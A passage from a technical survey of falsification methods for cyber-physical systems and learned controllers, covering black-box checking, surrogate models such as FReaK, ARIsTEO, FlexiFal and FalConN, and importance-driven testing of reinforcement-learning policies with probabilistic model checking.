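The best evidence that checking the early, crude models is worthwhile comes from Pellen and colleagues, who found, as mentioned earlier, that it takes only 3.4% of the queries. Their 77 benchmarks were Mealy machines that earlier researchers had learned from real products. The products included Bluetooth chips, servers for the SSH remote-login protocol, and software for DTLS, a protocol that encrypts network traffic. Thirty of the machines came from the industrial track of the 2019 RERS verification contest and described controllers from ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. The researchers simulated each machine, treated it as a black box, and repeated every experiment with 50 random seeds.

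Compared with the more common practice of model checking only the final model, the loop needed on average 27.2% as many of the learner's own queries and 1.9% as many test queries. Most of the reduction came from conformance testing, because the loop usually found the bug before the long final round of tests to confirm the model.

Some of the RERS machines were too large to learn in full within the budget, but black-box checking still found 94% of the violations in that set. One of these controllers has 3,966 states, but hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to expose all five of its violated requirements. A model can evidently be highly inaccurate and still contain the path to a failure. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the study, reports the two headline figures as 3% and 96%.

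The 2025 study also compared black-box checking with model-based testing that derived its tests from the requirement alone, without any learning. On a subset of the benchmarks, the researchers allowed this method ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed. It still missed about 30% of the violations in all 50 repetitions, while black-box checking found them all every time.

These systems are deterministic, with finitely many states and no continuous physics. An earlier learner had already modelled them successfully, so they are easier to learn than a system picked at random. The 3.4% figure does not carry over directly to a car, because no complete finite model of a car exists to compare against. The experiments also used simulations instead of real products, which saved time. According to the 2026 version, learning one SSH server took two days on the real implementation and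 takes about 40 seconds in simulation.

### How the method fails, and how to notice

An input alphabet can be too coarse to include the inputs that cause a failure. This probably happened in the competition with AT6b, which requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 50 for the first eight. To break the rule, a driver has to accelerate briskly without revving the engine. Random sampling, which could use any throttle value, broke the rule in all ten runs, while FalCAuN, limited to throttle values of 0, 50 and 100, never did. Another team had studied the model and steered its search towards an average throttle of 45%. Adding 45 to FalCAuN's list would show whether the alphabet was to blame. Running some random tests over the full input ranges alongside the learner is an easy way to catch this problem. If they find violations and the learner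 does not, the tester should suspect the alphabet first.

Finer alphabets require more simulations, however, because the learner must try every symbol from each new state. With six symbols, each state takes at least five additional simulations, so the competition's limit of 1,500 allows no more than about 300 states. With 11 throttle values instead of three, there would be 22 symbols, and the same limit would allow about 70 states.

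Coarse outputs also make different states hard to tell apart. Under AT1, a parked car and a car travelling at 100 both produce the symbol "below 120". The learner can distinguish them only with a further input sequence long enough to push one past 120 but not the other. Adding speed bands would show the difference immediately, but the learner would then have more distinctions to record as states.

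The model may also keep growing. A car's speed depends on everything the driver has done so far, and longer tests keep exposing finer differences, so no finite model captures them all. In Waga's experiments with varied thresholds, the guided method violated all 18 versions in one set and ended with models of about 45 states. In the set of 36, it failed to violate five, and the models grew to nearly 1,900 states on average, presumably because the loop kept refining them to look for the remaining violations. A tester can detect this growth by recording the number of states after each refinement and the share of counterexamples that turn out to be spurious. If the number of states keeps rising and the spurious share stays high, more simulations are unlikely to help much, and coarser outputs or a different kind of model may work better.

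Noise breaks the learner's assumption that the same inputs always give the same outputs. If sensor noise shifts the measured speed by a few tenths, a car close to 120 may be "below 120" in one run and "120 or more" in the next. Depending on the implementation, the learner either stops with a contradiction or adds states to account for the difference. The simplest check is to run a few dozen input sequences twice before learning begins and compare the output symbols. Fixing the simulator's random seed makes the outputs repeatable, but the model then describes the system under only one sequence of noise. Waga's poster about the toolkit, *FalCAuN*, lists stochastic systems as future work. Other software, such as the AALpy library that Rahman and Eisty describe, can learn models with probabilities on their transitions.

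Finally, some requirements concern events much shorter than a step. AT51, the first-gear rule, defines a shift by what happens within a tenth of a second. A model with two-second steps cannot represent that, and FalCAuN has no result for AT51 or the three related requirements. With steps of a tenth of a second, 30 seconds would require 300 steps, and each symbol would change the car's speed so little that the learner would have difficulty distinguishing neighbouring states.

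Even when the requirement fits the step, a violation can occur between two observations. The current version of FalCAuN also records the highest and lowest value within each step, which solves the problem for requirements that do not nest one time operator inside another. For nested requirements, the verdict on the discretised run can still differ from the verdict on the full signal, which is why the competition's validator failed to confirm some of FalCAuN's counterexamples. Testers who depend on such timing need a model that works directly with the real-valued signals.

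## Learning a continuous surrogate and searching it for violations

FalCAuN probably missed the violation of AT6b, which needs a moderate throttle, because it could choose only from a short list of throttle values. A surrogate that works with real-valued signals needs no such list, so the search can try a throttle of 45 or 45.3. The surrogate also replaces most of the slow simulations with arithmetic. When Menghi and colleagues timed their tools on the satellite model, one step of an ordinary search, which runs a single simulation, took about 139 minutes. One step of ARIsTEO took about 164 minutes, and in that time it ran one simulation, refitted its surrogate and tried up to 100 tests on it. Running 100 tests on the satellite model itself would have taken more than nine days.

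In exchange, the tester accepts a model that is slightly wrong almost everywhere. A continuous surrogate usually has small errors even on the runs it was trained on, whereas a learned Mealy machine reproduces its training runs.

### Lifting the state until it moves linearly

*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) introduced FReaK, which learns a linear model. In a linear model, each next value is a weighted sum of the current values and inputs, which makes reachable sets quick to compute. Cars and aircraft are not linear, so FReaK uses an idea that Bernard Koopman published in 1931. It describes the system with extra quantities calculated from the state and chosen to change in a nearly linear way. Engineers call this lifting the state.

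Suppose a boat cuts its engine, and drag slows it at a rate of 0.01v², where v is its speed in metres per second. From 10 m/s, it takes 10 seconds to slow to 5. A linear model of v fitted to that run halves the speed every 10 seconds, so from 5 m/s it predicts 2.5, while the boat would really be doing 3.3. Now track z = 1/v instead. By the chain rule,

dz/dt = −(1/v²) × dv/dt = 0.01

so z rises by 0.1 every 10 seconds, whatever the speed. From 5 m/s, z goes from 0.2 to 0.3, and 1/0.3 is 3.3. The same rule moves whole sets of states. If the boat starts anywhere between 5 and 10 m/s, z starts between 0.1 and 0.2 and ends between 0.2 and 0.3, so after 10 seconds the speed is between 3.3 and 5.

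This is exact only because the engine is off. If the engine adds an acceleration u, the equation becomes dz/dt = 0.01 − uz², which is no longer linear. Tracking z² as well does not help, because its rate of change contains z³, and so on. A practical tool has to track a limited number of quantities and accept an error. It also has to find useful quantities without access to the equations. In *Reachability of Koopman Linearized Systems Using Random Fourier Feature Observables*, Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues generated such quantities automatically, as cosines of randomly weighted sums of the state variables.

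### From simulation data to the next test

Write x for the original state, u for the inputs and z for the lifted list, which usually keeps the original variables among its entries. The model is then

z(k+1) = A z(k) + B u(k)

where k counts time steps. The tool chooses the matrices A and B that minimise the sum of ‖z(k+1) − A z(k) − B u(k)‖² over all recorded steps. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023) fits the continuous-time version, dz/dt = Az + Bu, to the motion of three vehicles.

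Applying the model repeatedly gives the state at any later step:

z(k) = A<sup>k</sup> z(0) + A<sup>k−1</sup> B u(0) + … + B u(k−1)

For a fixed starting state, the model's state at step k is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Varying each input over its permitted range gives every state the model can reach at that step, along with inputs that lead to each one.

A range of starting states is harder to handle because lifting makes the range curved. If the boat's list contains both v and 1/v, the starting speeds from 5 to 10 m/s form a curve. A box around that curve would include impossible pairs such as (10, 0.2), since a boat moving at 10 m/s has a reciprocal speed of 0.1. The paper on random Fourier features therefore encloses the curve in tighter, non-convex sets.

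FReaK then searches the reachable set for the least robust trajectory. In AT1, the speed limit is violated if the predicted speed reaches 120 at any step, so the solver must choose a step. It could solve one linear problem for each step and keep the lowest result, but more complicated requirements multiply the choices. For example, the levitating magnet must return to its tolerance band within two seconds and then stay there for one second. To find a violation, the solver has to pick a moment when the magnet is outside the band and then, for each possible recovery time, a later moment when it is outside again. FReaK represents these choices with binary variables, which makes the task a mixed-integer linear program.

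Solving that program is the slowest part of the method. According to a follow-up paper, *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025), the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of 0–1 variables. The paper relaxes the program and adds weights meant to offset errors in the learned model.

Finally, FReaK replays the solver's starting state and inputs on the system under test, and refits the model if the counterexample was spurious. On 16 of the 19 benchmarks in the 2022 falsification competition, FReaK needed fewer simulations on average than any participating tool. It also reliably found counterexamples on three problems where no tool had done so before.

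### ARIsTEO: four coefficients and a cheap search

ARIsTEO skips the lifting and predicts the next output from the last few outputs and inputs. For one input u and one output y, the settings that Khandait and colleagues list for the 2026 competition give

y(t) = a₁ y(t−1) + a₂ y(t−2) + b₁ u(t−2) + b₂ u(t−3)

plus an error term, so the tool has only four coefficients to fit. One simulation is enough to start with. A 24-hour satellite run, sampled about 32 times a second, gives roughly 2.8 million data points. ARIsTEO then follows the usual loop, with a standard falsification search of the surrogate. Refitting changes only the coefficients, so it cannot repair an equation of the wrong form.

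Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, which searches the system directly, on five models that run quickly. They report that ARIsTEO found 23.9% more violations. This figure is a difference in percentage points, and most of it comes from the automatic transmission model, where ARIsTEO succeeded in about 95% of runs and S-TaLiRo in about 8%. On two smart-home models, both tools succeeded in roughly 7% of runs. These models have more outputs and shorter simulations, which makes an accurate surrogate harder to build. The average times, 19 hours for ARIsTEO and 25 for S-TaLiRo, are estimates of how long the same number of steps would take on a model as slow as the satellite.

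On the satellite, ARIsTEO found a violation of each of the three requirements under both sets of input ranges, taking about four hours per violation. S-TaLiRo found neither of the two more serious violations in the same time, though four hours was only enough for it to run about two simulations. ARIsTEO succeeded in its first iteration every time, so the satellite study did not test whether refinement works.

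### FlexiFal: networks and trees

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, a tool that offers two kinds of surrogate. The first is a neural network that takes a starting state, a list of input values and a time, and outputs the state at that time. A neural-network verifier can determine whether any permitted input makes the network output a forbidden state. Alternatively, an adversarial attack, an algorithm for finding inputs that make a network err, can look for such an input without covering every case. The verifier was usually faster, but the attack found some rare failures in cases where the verifier ran out of time.

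When a counterexample is spurious, FlexiFal removes that single point from the search and leaves the network unchanged. This corrects very little in a continuous space, because the search can still return an almost identical point. The network-based method falsified 14 of 37 problems. It could not attempt many of the others because it handles only requirements of the form "never enter this region".

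FlexiFal's other surrogate, a decision tree, predicts a run's robustness from its inputs. Each branch tests whether an input is above or below a threshold, and each leaf gives the average robustness of the runs that reach it. A hypothetical leaf for AT1 could contain runs with the first three throttle values above 80 and the first brake value below 20. FlexiFal selects the leaves with negative predicted robustness, or those nearest zero if there are none. It then simulates the real system on random inputs that meet each leaf's conditions. If none of these runs violates the requirement, FlexiFal adds them to the data and grows the tree again.

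The tree falsified 33 of the 37 problems. For the F-16, it trained in about 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.4 hours for the network. It found one crash after 400 simulations and 50 crashes after 500, because once it has identified a region of failing inputs, it needs few simulations to find more failures there. AT1 was one of the four problems it failed to falsify, presumably because few random runs come near the extreme inputs that violate AT1. Kundu and colleagues also chose the number of training runs for each problem by trial and error, and the reported simulation counts do not appear to include the failed attempts, which would add to the number of simulations a tester with a new system has to run.

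### Learning the equations of motion

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, argue that linear models struggle with systems that have several resting points or repeating cycles. Their tool, FalConN, learns a nonlinear differential equation instead:

dx/dt = f<sub>known</sub>(x, u, t) + f<sub>θ</sub>(x, u, t)

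The equation's first term contains any physics the engineer already knows, and the second is a neural network. A numerical solver integrates the equation to predict a whole run, and training adjusts the network until the predicted runs match the recorded ones.

FalConN next replaces the network with a short formula. It finds the formula by symbolic regression, which searches expressions built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine for one that reproduces the network's rates of change. A formula has exact derivatives and suits fast optimisers. In the last step, an optimiser solves an optimal control problem. It chooses the input at every time step to make the robustness as low as possible, using the formula to link each state to the next.

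The optimiser needs a smooth objective, but robustness uses minimums and maximums, which have sharp corners. FalConN approximates the minimum of m values by

min(a₁, …, a<sub>m</sub>) ≈ −(1/c) ln(e<sup>−c·a₁</sup> + … + e<sup>−c·a<sub>m</sub></sup>)

where a larger c gives a closer approximation. The result can be too low by up to ln(m)/c. Kötz and colleagues used c = 2, so with ten equal values it is too low by about 1.15. For the magnet, whose tolerance is 0.065 at a target position of 2, that is a large error. FalConN therefore uses the exact robustness when it replays a candidate on the real system.

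They tested FalConN on three requirements for the magnet, with ten runs each and at most ten experiments per run. It found a violation of the 3% tolerance requirement in all ten runs, after 3.0 experiments on average, and of the 4% version in all ten, after 2.4. It found a violation of the third requirement, about how the magnet settles in its first three seconds, in six runs. On the 4% version, FReaK had needed 31 simulations in one competition format and 534 in the other.

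The comparison favours FalConN. Khandait and colleagues specify that the magnet's target may jump at most once every three seconds in one format and must have exactly three constant segments in the other. FalConN could change the target at every time step, as often as every 0.2 seconds on the two tolerance requirements, and its counterexamples do move the target rapidly. The magnet has two seconds to settle, which is harder when its target keeps moving. The experiment therefore does not show that FalConN would beat FReaK on the same problem. It does show that the surrogate was accurate enough to plan with. In one run, the optimiser predicted a robustness of −2.13 and the real system scored −2.014.

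### Exact analysis of an inexact model

The tools differ in how much of their work on the surrogate is formal, in the sense of covering every case.

| Method | Formal part | Heuristic part |
|---|---|---|
| FReaK | Reachable sets and the least robust trajectory of the linear model | Choice of lifted quantities, fit to data |
| ARIsTEO | Only the requirement and its robustness score | Form of the equation, search of the surrogate |
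| FlexiFal, network with verifier | Whether any input takes the network into the forbidden region | Network design, training data |
| FlexiFal, decision tree | Only the requirement and its robustness score | Choice of region, random simulations inside it |
| FalConN | Only the requirement and its robustness score | Network, formula, smoothing, local optimiser |

When a heuristic search of a surrogate finds no violation, the tester cannot tell whether the surrogate has none or the search missed one. An exact analysis determines which is true. If the surrogate has no violation, searching it for longer is pointless, and the next simulation should be used to improve the surrogate.

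Exact optimisation also favours inputs where the model underestimates robustness, because it looks for the lowest predicted value. Some spurious counterexamples are therefore normal, and replaying them corrects the underestimates. Overestimates are more dangerous. If the model predicts a top speed of 110 where the real car reaches 121, the search is unlikely to select that input, and the error may persist through every refit. Occasional random simulations can catch such errors with little extra computation.

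A proof that the surrogate is safe applies to the real system only with a bound on the surrogate's error. Suppose the lowest robustness the surrogate can produce on AT1 is +3. If its predicted speed is proven to be within 1 of the real speed, the real car's robustness is at least +2 and the requirement holds.

Such bounds are hard to get, partly because errors accumulate. If each step adds an error of at most δ and the model can stretch an existing error by a factor of up to L, the error after n steps is at most

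δ(1 + L + L² + … + L<sup>n−1</sup>)

With δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, this is 1 if L = 1 and about 26 if L = 1.05. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) therefore limits the stretching factor, or Lipschitz constant, when training its surrogate.

The per-step error also needs a bound, and a small average error on the training data doesn't provide one. *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* (2025) uses a kind of Koopman model whose error bound shrinks as the data points get closer together. But the data must cover the whole region of interest, and halving the gaps between points takes roughly 2<sup>n</sup> times as many points for a system with n state variables. For the F-16 model's 16 variables, that is a factor of 65,536. *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman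 Spectral Uncertainty* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only with a stated probability.

### How to spot a bad surrogate

The simplest check on the surrogate needs no extra simulations. The tester records the surrogate's predicted robustness before each replay and compares it with the real value afterward. This is a fair test because the surrogate has not yet been fitted to that run. A few spurious counterexamples are normal during learning, as long as the gap between predicted and real robustness shrinks. If the gap stays the same after several refits, the form of the model is probably wrong, and more data will not fix it. The tester can then try a larger set of lifted quantities, a different equation, or a direct search of the system.

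It also helps to look at how the error changes over time. A surrogate that follows a car closely within each gear but diverges at every shift is averaging over behaviours that it should model separately. Kötz and colleagues left mode switching to future work and chose the magnet partly because it does not switch modes. A surrogate that fits poorly can still be useful, however. ARIsTEO's linear model did very well on the automatic transmission, which changes gear, presumably because the model only had to show which way to move the pedals.

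A formula that predicts well one step ahead can still predict a whole run poorly. In one of Kötz and colleagues' experiments, the most complex formula matched the rates of change best, but a simpler one predicted complete trajectories better. They select formulas by how well they predict complete trajectories, and discard any that omit the input or become unstable in simulation.

The inputs used to test the surrogate should also resemble those the search will try. *On Koopman-based surrogate models for non-holonomic robots* (2023), which models wheeled robots that cannot move sideways, found larger prediction errors with random control inputs than with constant ones. A surrogate tested only at steady throttle may predict poorly when the optimiser switches between throttle and brake.

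When FalConN needed more than one iteration, it was usually because its optimiser had stopped without a solution, so testers should check the solver's status before blaming the surrogate. Kötz and colleagues did not count violations from these failed optimisations, which is reasonable when measuring a method. But for someone testing a real system, a violation that appears on replay is a counterexample however the input was found.

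## Using probabilistic model checking to choose where to test a learned controller

The methods described so far search for an input and then judge the whole run it produces. If the controller is a trained policy, a function that picks an action in each state, the tester can instead put the policy in a chosen state and see what it does. Most such policies come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. There are usually too many states to test them all, but in most of them the choice of action hardly matters. On an empty road, for example, a car is safe whether it brakes or coasts. Probabilistic model checking can find the states where the choice does matter before anyone tests the policy.

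The tester first models the policy's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. Here the controller chooses the actions, and the probabilities cover what it does not control, such as wind, a slippery road or other drivers. Probabilistic model checking computes the highest and lowest probabilities, over all possible policies, of meeting a requirement in this MDP.

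### Bounds on an untested policy

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use those two extremes as bounds. Whatever the policy under test does, it cannot be safer than the best possible policy or less safe than the worst. Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. If the first action is a, the best possible chance of staying safe for n steps is

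opt(s, a, n) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s, a, s′) × opt(s′, n−1)

The optimistic estimate, opt(s, n), is the largest of these values over all actions. The pessimistic estimate, pes(s, n), comes from the same calculation with the smallest value at every step. Both are 0 in a forbidden state, and both are 1 in any other state when no steps remain.

A state is important if the choice of action there changes the best outcome still possible:

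importance(s) = max<sub>a</sub> opt(s, a, n) − min<sub>a</sub> opt(s, a, n)

The algorithm then works like this:

1. Compute both estimates for every state.
2. Label a state safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the required probability. Label it a failure state if its optimistic estimate falls below that probability.
3. Stop if the largest gap between the two estimates is below a chosen tolerance, or if the test budget has run out.
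4. Otherwise, rank the states by importance and record which action the policy picks in each of the top m.
5. Delete every other action from those m states and return to step 1.

Deleting actions can only lower the optimistic estimate and raise the pessimistic one, because the maximum and minimum are taken over fewer choices. If the algorithm queries every state, each state has one action left and the two estimates are equal, so the process always finishes. It often finishes much earlier, because the pessimistic estimate already covers the worst case for every unqueried state.

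### One query, three states

Suppose a car must stay safe with probability 0.95. In state A, braking gives a 0.99 chance of staying safe and coasting gives 0.60. In state B, braking gives 0.99 and coasting gives 0.98. No later decision affects these numbers. In an earlier state, C, the car can either continue, which leads to A or B with equal probability, or slow down early, which gives a 0.97 chance of staying safe.

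| State | Best chance after each action | Importance | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | brake 0.99, coast 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| B | brake 0.99, coast 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| C | continue 0.99, slow down 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

B is safe whatever the policy does there, so it needs no test. A has the highest importance, so the tester queries it first. If the policy brakes, the tester deletes coasting, and A's pessimistic estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.99. C's estimate rises to 0.97, the value of slowing down, because continuing now gives at worst 0.985, the average of 0.99 and 0.98. Both estimates are now above 0.95, so one query is enough to show that all three states are safe.

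If the policy coasts instead, A's optimistic estimate drops to 0.60 and A becomes a failure state. Continuing from C now gives at best about 0.80, the average of 0.60 and 0.99, compared with 0.97 for slowing down. C's importance rises from 0.02 to about 0.18, and the tester queries C next. The search therefore works backwards from a failure to the earlier decisions that could have avoided it.

The ranking does not depend on how likely the policy is to reach a state, so a state the car would never enter can rank first if a wrong choice there would be disastrous.

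### What the experiments found

Pranger and colleagues first tested their algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid in which an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. The agent can face four ways, so there are 196 states. Tiles next to the lava are slippery, and a step forward there succeeds only one time in three. The requirement was to avoid the lava with probability 1. For a policy trained from a single starting position, the algorithm classified every state after 33 queries, covering about 17% of the states, and found 145 safe states and 51 failure states. Querying in random order required testing nearly all 196 states. A second policy, trained from random starting positions, was safe in every state where safety was possible, and the algorithm established this in one round of queries.

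In the second experiment, a drone had to avoid buildings with probability 0.95, in a model with 25,517 states. The researchers tested five controllers that another group had designed specifically to be safe, one for each level of wind. At the three lower wind levels, the controllers were safe in every state where safety was possible. At the two higher levels, they failed in 15 and 775 states from which a better controller could have met the requirement.

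Random testing was less useful. At the second-highest wind level, it produced about 613 failed tests from 50,000 queries. Each run took at most three steps, which allows for roughly 17,000 tests. If their starting states were spread evenly, only about ten tests began in one of the 15 states where the controller was at fault. Most of the other failures must have come from states where no controller could have met the requirement, or from chance failures in states where the controller does meet it.

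Testers without a model need another way to exclude hopeless situations. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeds on the same test. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, run each test on a set of policies and keep it if at least one passes. Both checks can discard a real defect if the reference policies share it. With an accurate MDP, testers can tell whether each state is hopeless from the first round's optimistic estimate, computed before they delete any actions.

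Ranking also shortened the drone analysis, which at the lowest wind level took about 270 seconds with ranking and 1,793 seconds in random order. Querying the controller took only about 0.02 seconds in either case. Computing the estimates took about 110 seconds less with ranking, which accounts for only a small part of the roughly 1,520 seconds saved.

When queries take this little computation, it may be simpler to query every state the policy can reach and check the result once. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to a probabilistic model checker, does this. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that the tool starts at the initial state and adds only the states that can follow the policy's chosen action. In *COOL-MC* (2026), a trained policy for maintaining a network of bridges had 22,394 reachable states, well within the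 tool's capacity. Importance ranking makes more sense when each query takes a lot of time or effort, for example because it requires a run on real hardware. Ranking also suits testers who want to know what the policy would do in states it does not normally reach.

The same algorithm can test performance by using expected reward instead of the probability of staying safe. On a 426-state map of part of Barcelona, it focused on road crossings, where a wrong turn causes the longest delays, and found several where the policy made poor choices.

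### Testing a sample of similar states

The third experiment used the Atari game *Skiing*, where the skier must avoid trees and poles. The model has about 2.2 million states, and testing the policy from all the important ones takes a long time. Pranger and colleagues therefore grouped states with similar positions, speeds and importance into clusters. They ran the policy for a number of steps from 20% of the states in each cluster, then labelled the whole cluster unsafe if any run failed and safe otherwise.

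Clustering the states, with 25 per cluster on average, reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Total time fell less, from 127 to 86 minutes. Larger clusters saved fewer tests because a single failure caused more safe states to be marked unsafe, which led to more testing around them.

Clustering removes the guarantee for states labelled safe. Suppose a cluster has 25 states and the tester picks five at random to test. If the policy fails in only one of the 25, the tester misses it 80% of the time. If it fails in five, the tester misses all of them about 29% of the time. The method assumes that the policy behaves alike in similar states, but neural networks sometimes behave differently in them. A wrong label can also make the estimates for other states wrong, because the algorithm uses each cluster's label to compute them. A tester who needs the guarantee can use clustering to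 find failures quickly and then query the important states in the supposedly safe clusters one by one.

### Building the model from simulations

Pranger and colleagues take the MDP as given, but for most real systems someone has to build it. *Mosaic*, by Xie, Song and colleagues (2023), builds one from simulation data. The researchers ran each system 20,000 times with random inputs and recorded its state, the controller's actions and the robustness at each moment. They then compressed the state to three numbers and divided each number's range into ten intervals. Each cell of the resulting grid became one state of the MDP. For each cell and action, the probability of moving to another cell is the share of recorded moves that ended there. If a cell contained both safe and unsafe moments, a classifier split it. The finished models had hundreds to a few thousand states.

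Mosaic uses the model to guide falsification. It runs a candidate input on the system under test and takes the system's state five seconds into the run. It then uses the model checker to determine whether the system has more than an 80% chance of reaching a dangerous cell within ten steps from that state. If so, Mosaic keeps the input as a starting point for local search, which makes small changes to the input to lower the robustness. Counterexamples can't be spurious because they all come from runs of the system itself.

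The researchers tried this on 16 problems involving neural-network controllers for cruise control, fuel injection and a chemical reactor, and report that Mosaic did best on 13. These results need some caution because three of Mosaic's average times and simulation counts for cruise control appear identically under a different method and requirement, which looks like a copying error. On the four cruise-control problems with controllers whose results have no such repeats, Mosaic succeeded in 67 of 120 runs, the optimiser-based tool Breach in 25, and random search in 7. A version of Mosaic that replaced the model check with random sampling succeeded in 56, so most of the advantage over Breach came from combining random exploration with local search, and less came from the MDP.

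That addition also required many simulations. Successful runs typically took 50 to 100, but this figure does not appear to include the 20,000 needed to build each model. For one cruise controller, plain random search found a violation in a third of its runs, after 47 simulations on average, so the 20,000 random simulations used to build that controller's model almost certainly contained violations. Building a model would be easier to justify for a tester with many requirements to check on the same controller.

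Xie and colleagues evaluated their models by how often a cell's safe or unsafe label matched the true state. The labels matched 92% of the time on average and 86% of the time for cruise control. This accuracy is weak evidence that the transition probabilities are right. If dangerous states are rare, a model that labelled every cell safe would also score well.

A model built this way would also be hard to use for ranking decisions by importance. The data come from the controller's own behaviour, so if the controller always brakes in state A, there is no record of what would happen if it coasted. To rank decisions, a tester has to try actions that the controller would not choose.

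### Learning the model through chosen tests

Probabilistic black-box checking does try such actions. It extends the black-box checking loop to systems whose response to the same input varies by chance. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) implements it in the tool ProbBBC. The learner repeats input sequences many times, estimates how often each output follows, and treats two histories as the same state if their output frequencies are statistically indistinguishable.

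The model checker then returns a strategy, which is a rule for choosing each input based on what has happened so far. The strategy makes the chosen event as likely as possible, and for testing that event is a failure. A fixed list of inputs is usually less likely to cause a failure, since the best next input depends on earlier random outcomes.

One replay cannot confirm a probability, so ProbBBC runs the strategy many times on the system and tests whether the observed frequency matches the prediction. To get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run

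N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests, rounded up. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, that is 4,612, close to the 5,000 the researchers used. If the frequencies differ, ProbBBC looks for a short sequence whose observed frequency disagrees with the model and gives it to the learner. If they agree, it looks for other differences with random inputs.

On a messaging server that crashes at random, the maximum probability of a crash within 17 messages was 0.815, and ProbBBC's strategies achieved 0.808 on average. The comparison between prediction and system was essential on some problems. In a slot-machine game with 471 states, the best possible chance of winning the prize within 14 moves was about 0.50. ProbBBC reached 0.49 with the comparison and 0.005 without it.

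ProbBBC also learned to steer a robot across a field with unreliable footing. On the larger of two fixed maps, with 72 states, its strategies reached the goal with probability 0.67, the best possible. An earlier tool, which mostly repeated whatever strategy looked best so far, averaged 0.07. The inputs in this task are the robot's own moves. Importance-driven testing needs an MDP of this kind, so the two methods could in principle work together.

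ProbBBC takes a lot of data. It used 1.5 million steps on that 72-state map and 15 million on the slot machine. At one step per second, the 1.5 million steps would take more than 17 days. The method also assumes that the system has finitely many states and that its outputs are detailed enough to identify which state came next.

### Giving the surroundings the choice

In the MDPs that Pranger and colleagues use, the surroundings follow fixed probabilities. In *Learning in Uppaal for Test Case Generation for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gu proposes instead that the surroundings choose their actions and that the system under test be the part the learner cannot control. The tester builds a model in Uppaal, a model checker for systems with timing constraints, and uses reinforcement learning to train the surroundings to make the system fail. In Gu's example, an autonomous wheel loader in a quarry has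 to tip stones into a truck. A hostile truck might learn to park at the wrong angle just as the bucket opens. The tester can also train friendly or indifferent surroundings by changing the reward.

Each learned strategy becomes a set of tests. Uppaal then ranks the tests by statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from many simulated runs of the model. The tester starts with the tests most likely to reveal a bug. The ranking consists of statistical estimates about a model, so Gu goes too far in describing these tests as proven to be more likely to find bugs. The proposal includes no experiments. Its advantage over adversaries trained without a verified model is that the tester can express timing rules precisely and check the strategy against them before using the real system.

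### Finding critical states without a model

Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, look for critical states using only a simulator. They tested agents trained to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* A depth-first search plays through a level, and whenever Mario dies, it backs up and tries another action. The boundary states are the states on the path to the goal where the search had to back up. Mario can still survive from a boundary state, but one wrong action can make his death certain. If the game were deterministic, a boundary state would have an importance of 1, the maximum.

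The search repeats each action several times because the game can respond differently to the same action. If the rarest outcome has probability p, seeing it at least once with confidence c takes log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) repetitions, which is about 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9.

The tester then plays the recorded actions up to a boundary state, hands control to the agent for 40 steps, and repeats this ten times. An agent with a large set of moves died in about 38% of these tests, and one that could only run and jump to the right died in about 10%. Tests that started a little before or after the boundary revealed deaths that tests from the exact boundary states missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken days on a cluster.

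This approach limits coverage because the search finds critical states along one successful path. The tests provide no evidence about parts of the level that the path avoids, so an agent that passes every test may still fail there.

A simulator can also measure how much one decision matters. *DiVeR* (2026), which concerns choosing between a robot's candidate actions, does this to check another measure of importance that takes less computation. It saved 500 simulated states, tried several actions from each, and let the robot's usual policy finish the task. It defined the importance of a decision as the success rate after the best action minus the average success rate over all the candidates. State A from the earlier example would score 0.99 minus about 0.80, or roughly 0.20. This measure assumes that the robot's actual policy takes over after the action, whereas Pranger's assumes the best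 possible behaviour. However, every value is an estimate from a limited number of runs, so it cannot support a guarantee.

### When the model is wrong

The main objection to importance-driven testing is that its result is only as good as the MDP. Pranger and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee holds under the given model. Small errors can matter over a long run. If the model and the real system disagree about the next state with probability at most ε at each step, their probabilities of staying safe for n steps can differ by up to

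1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

With ε = 0.001 and the 200 steps used for *Skiing*, this is about 0.18. A controller with a safety probability of 0.95 in the model could then have a true safety probability of 0.77. An error in the model can also make the tester miss an important state. If the model omits ice, braking and coasting may look equally safe on a bend where only one of them is, and the tester will not query the policy there.

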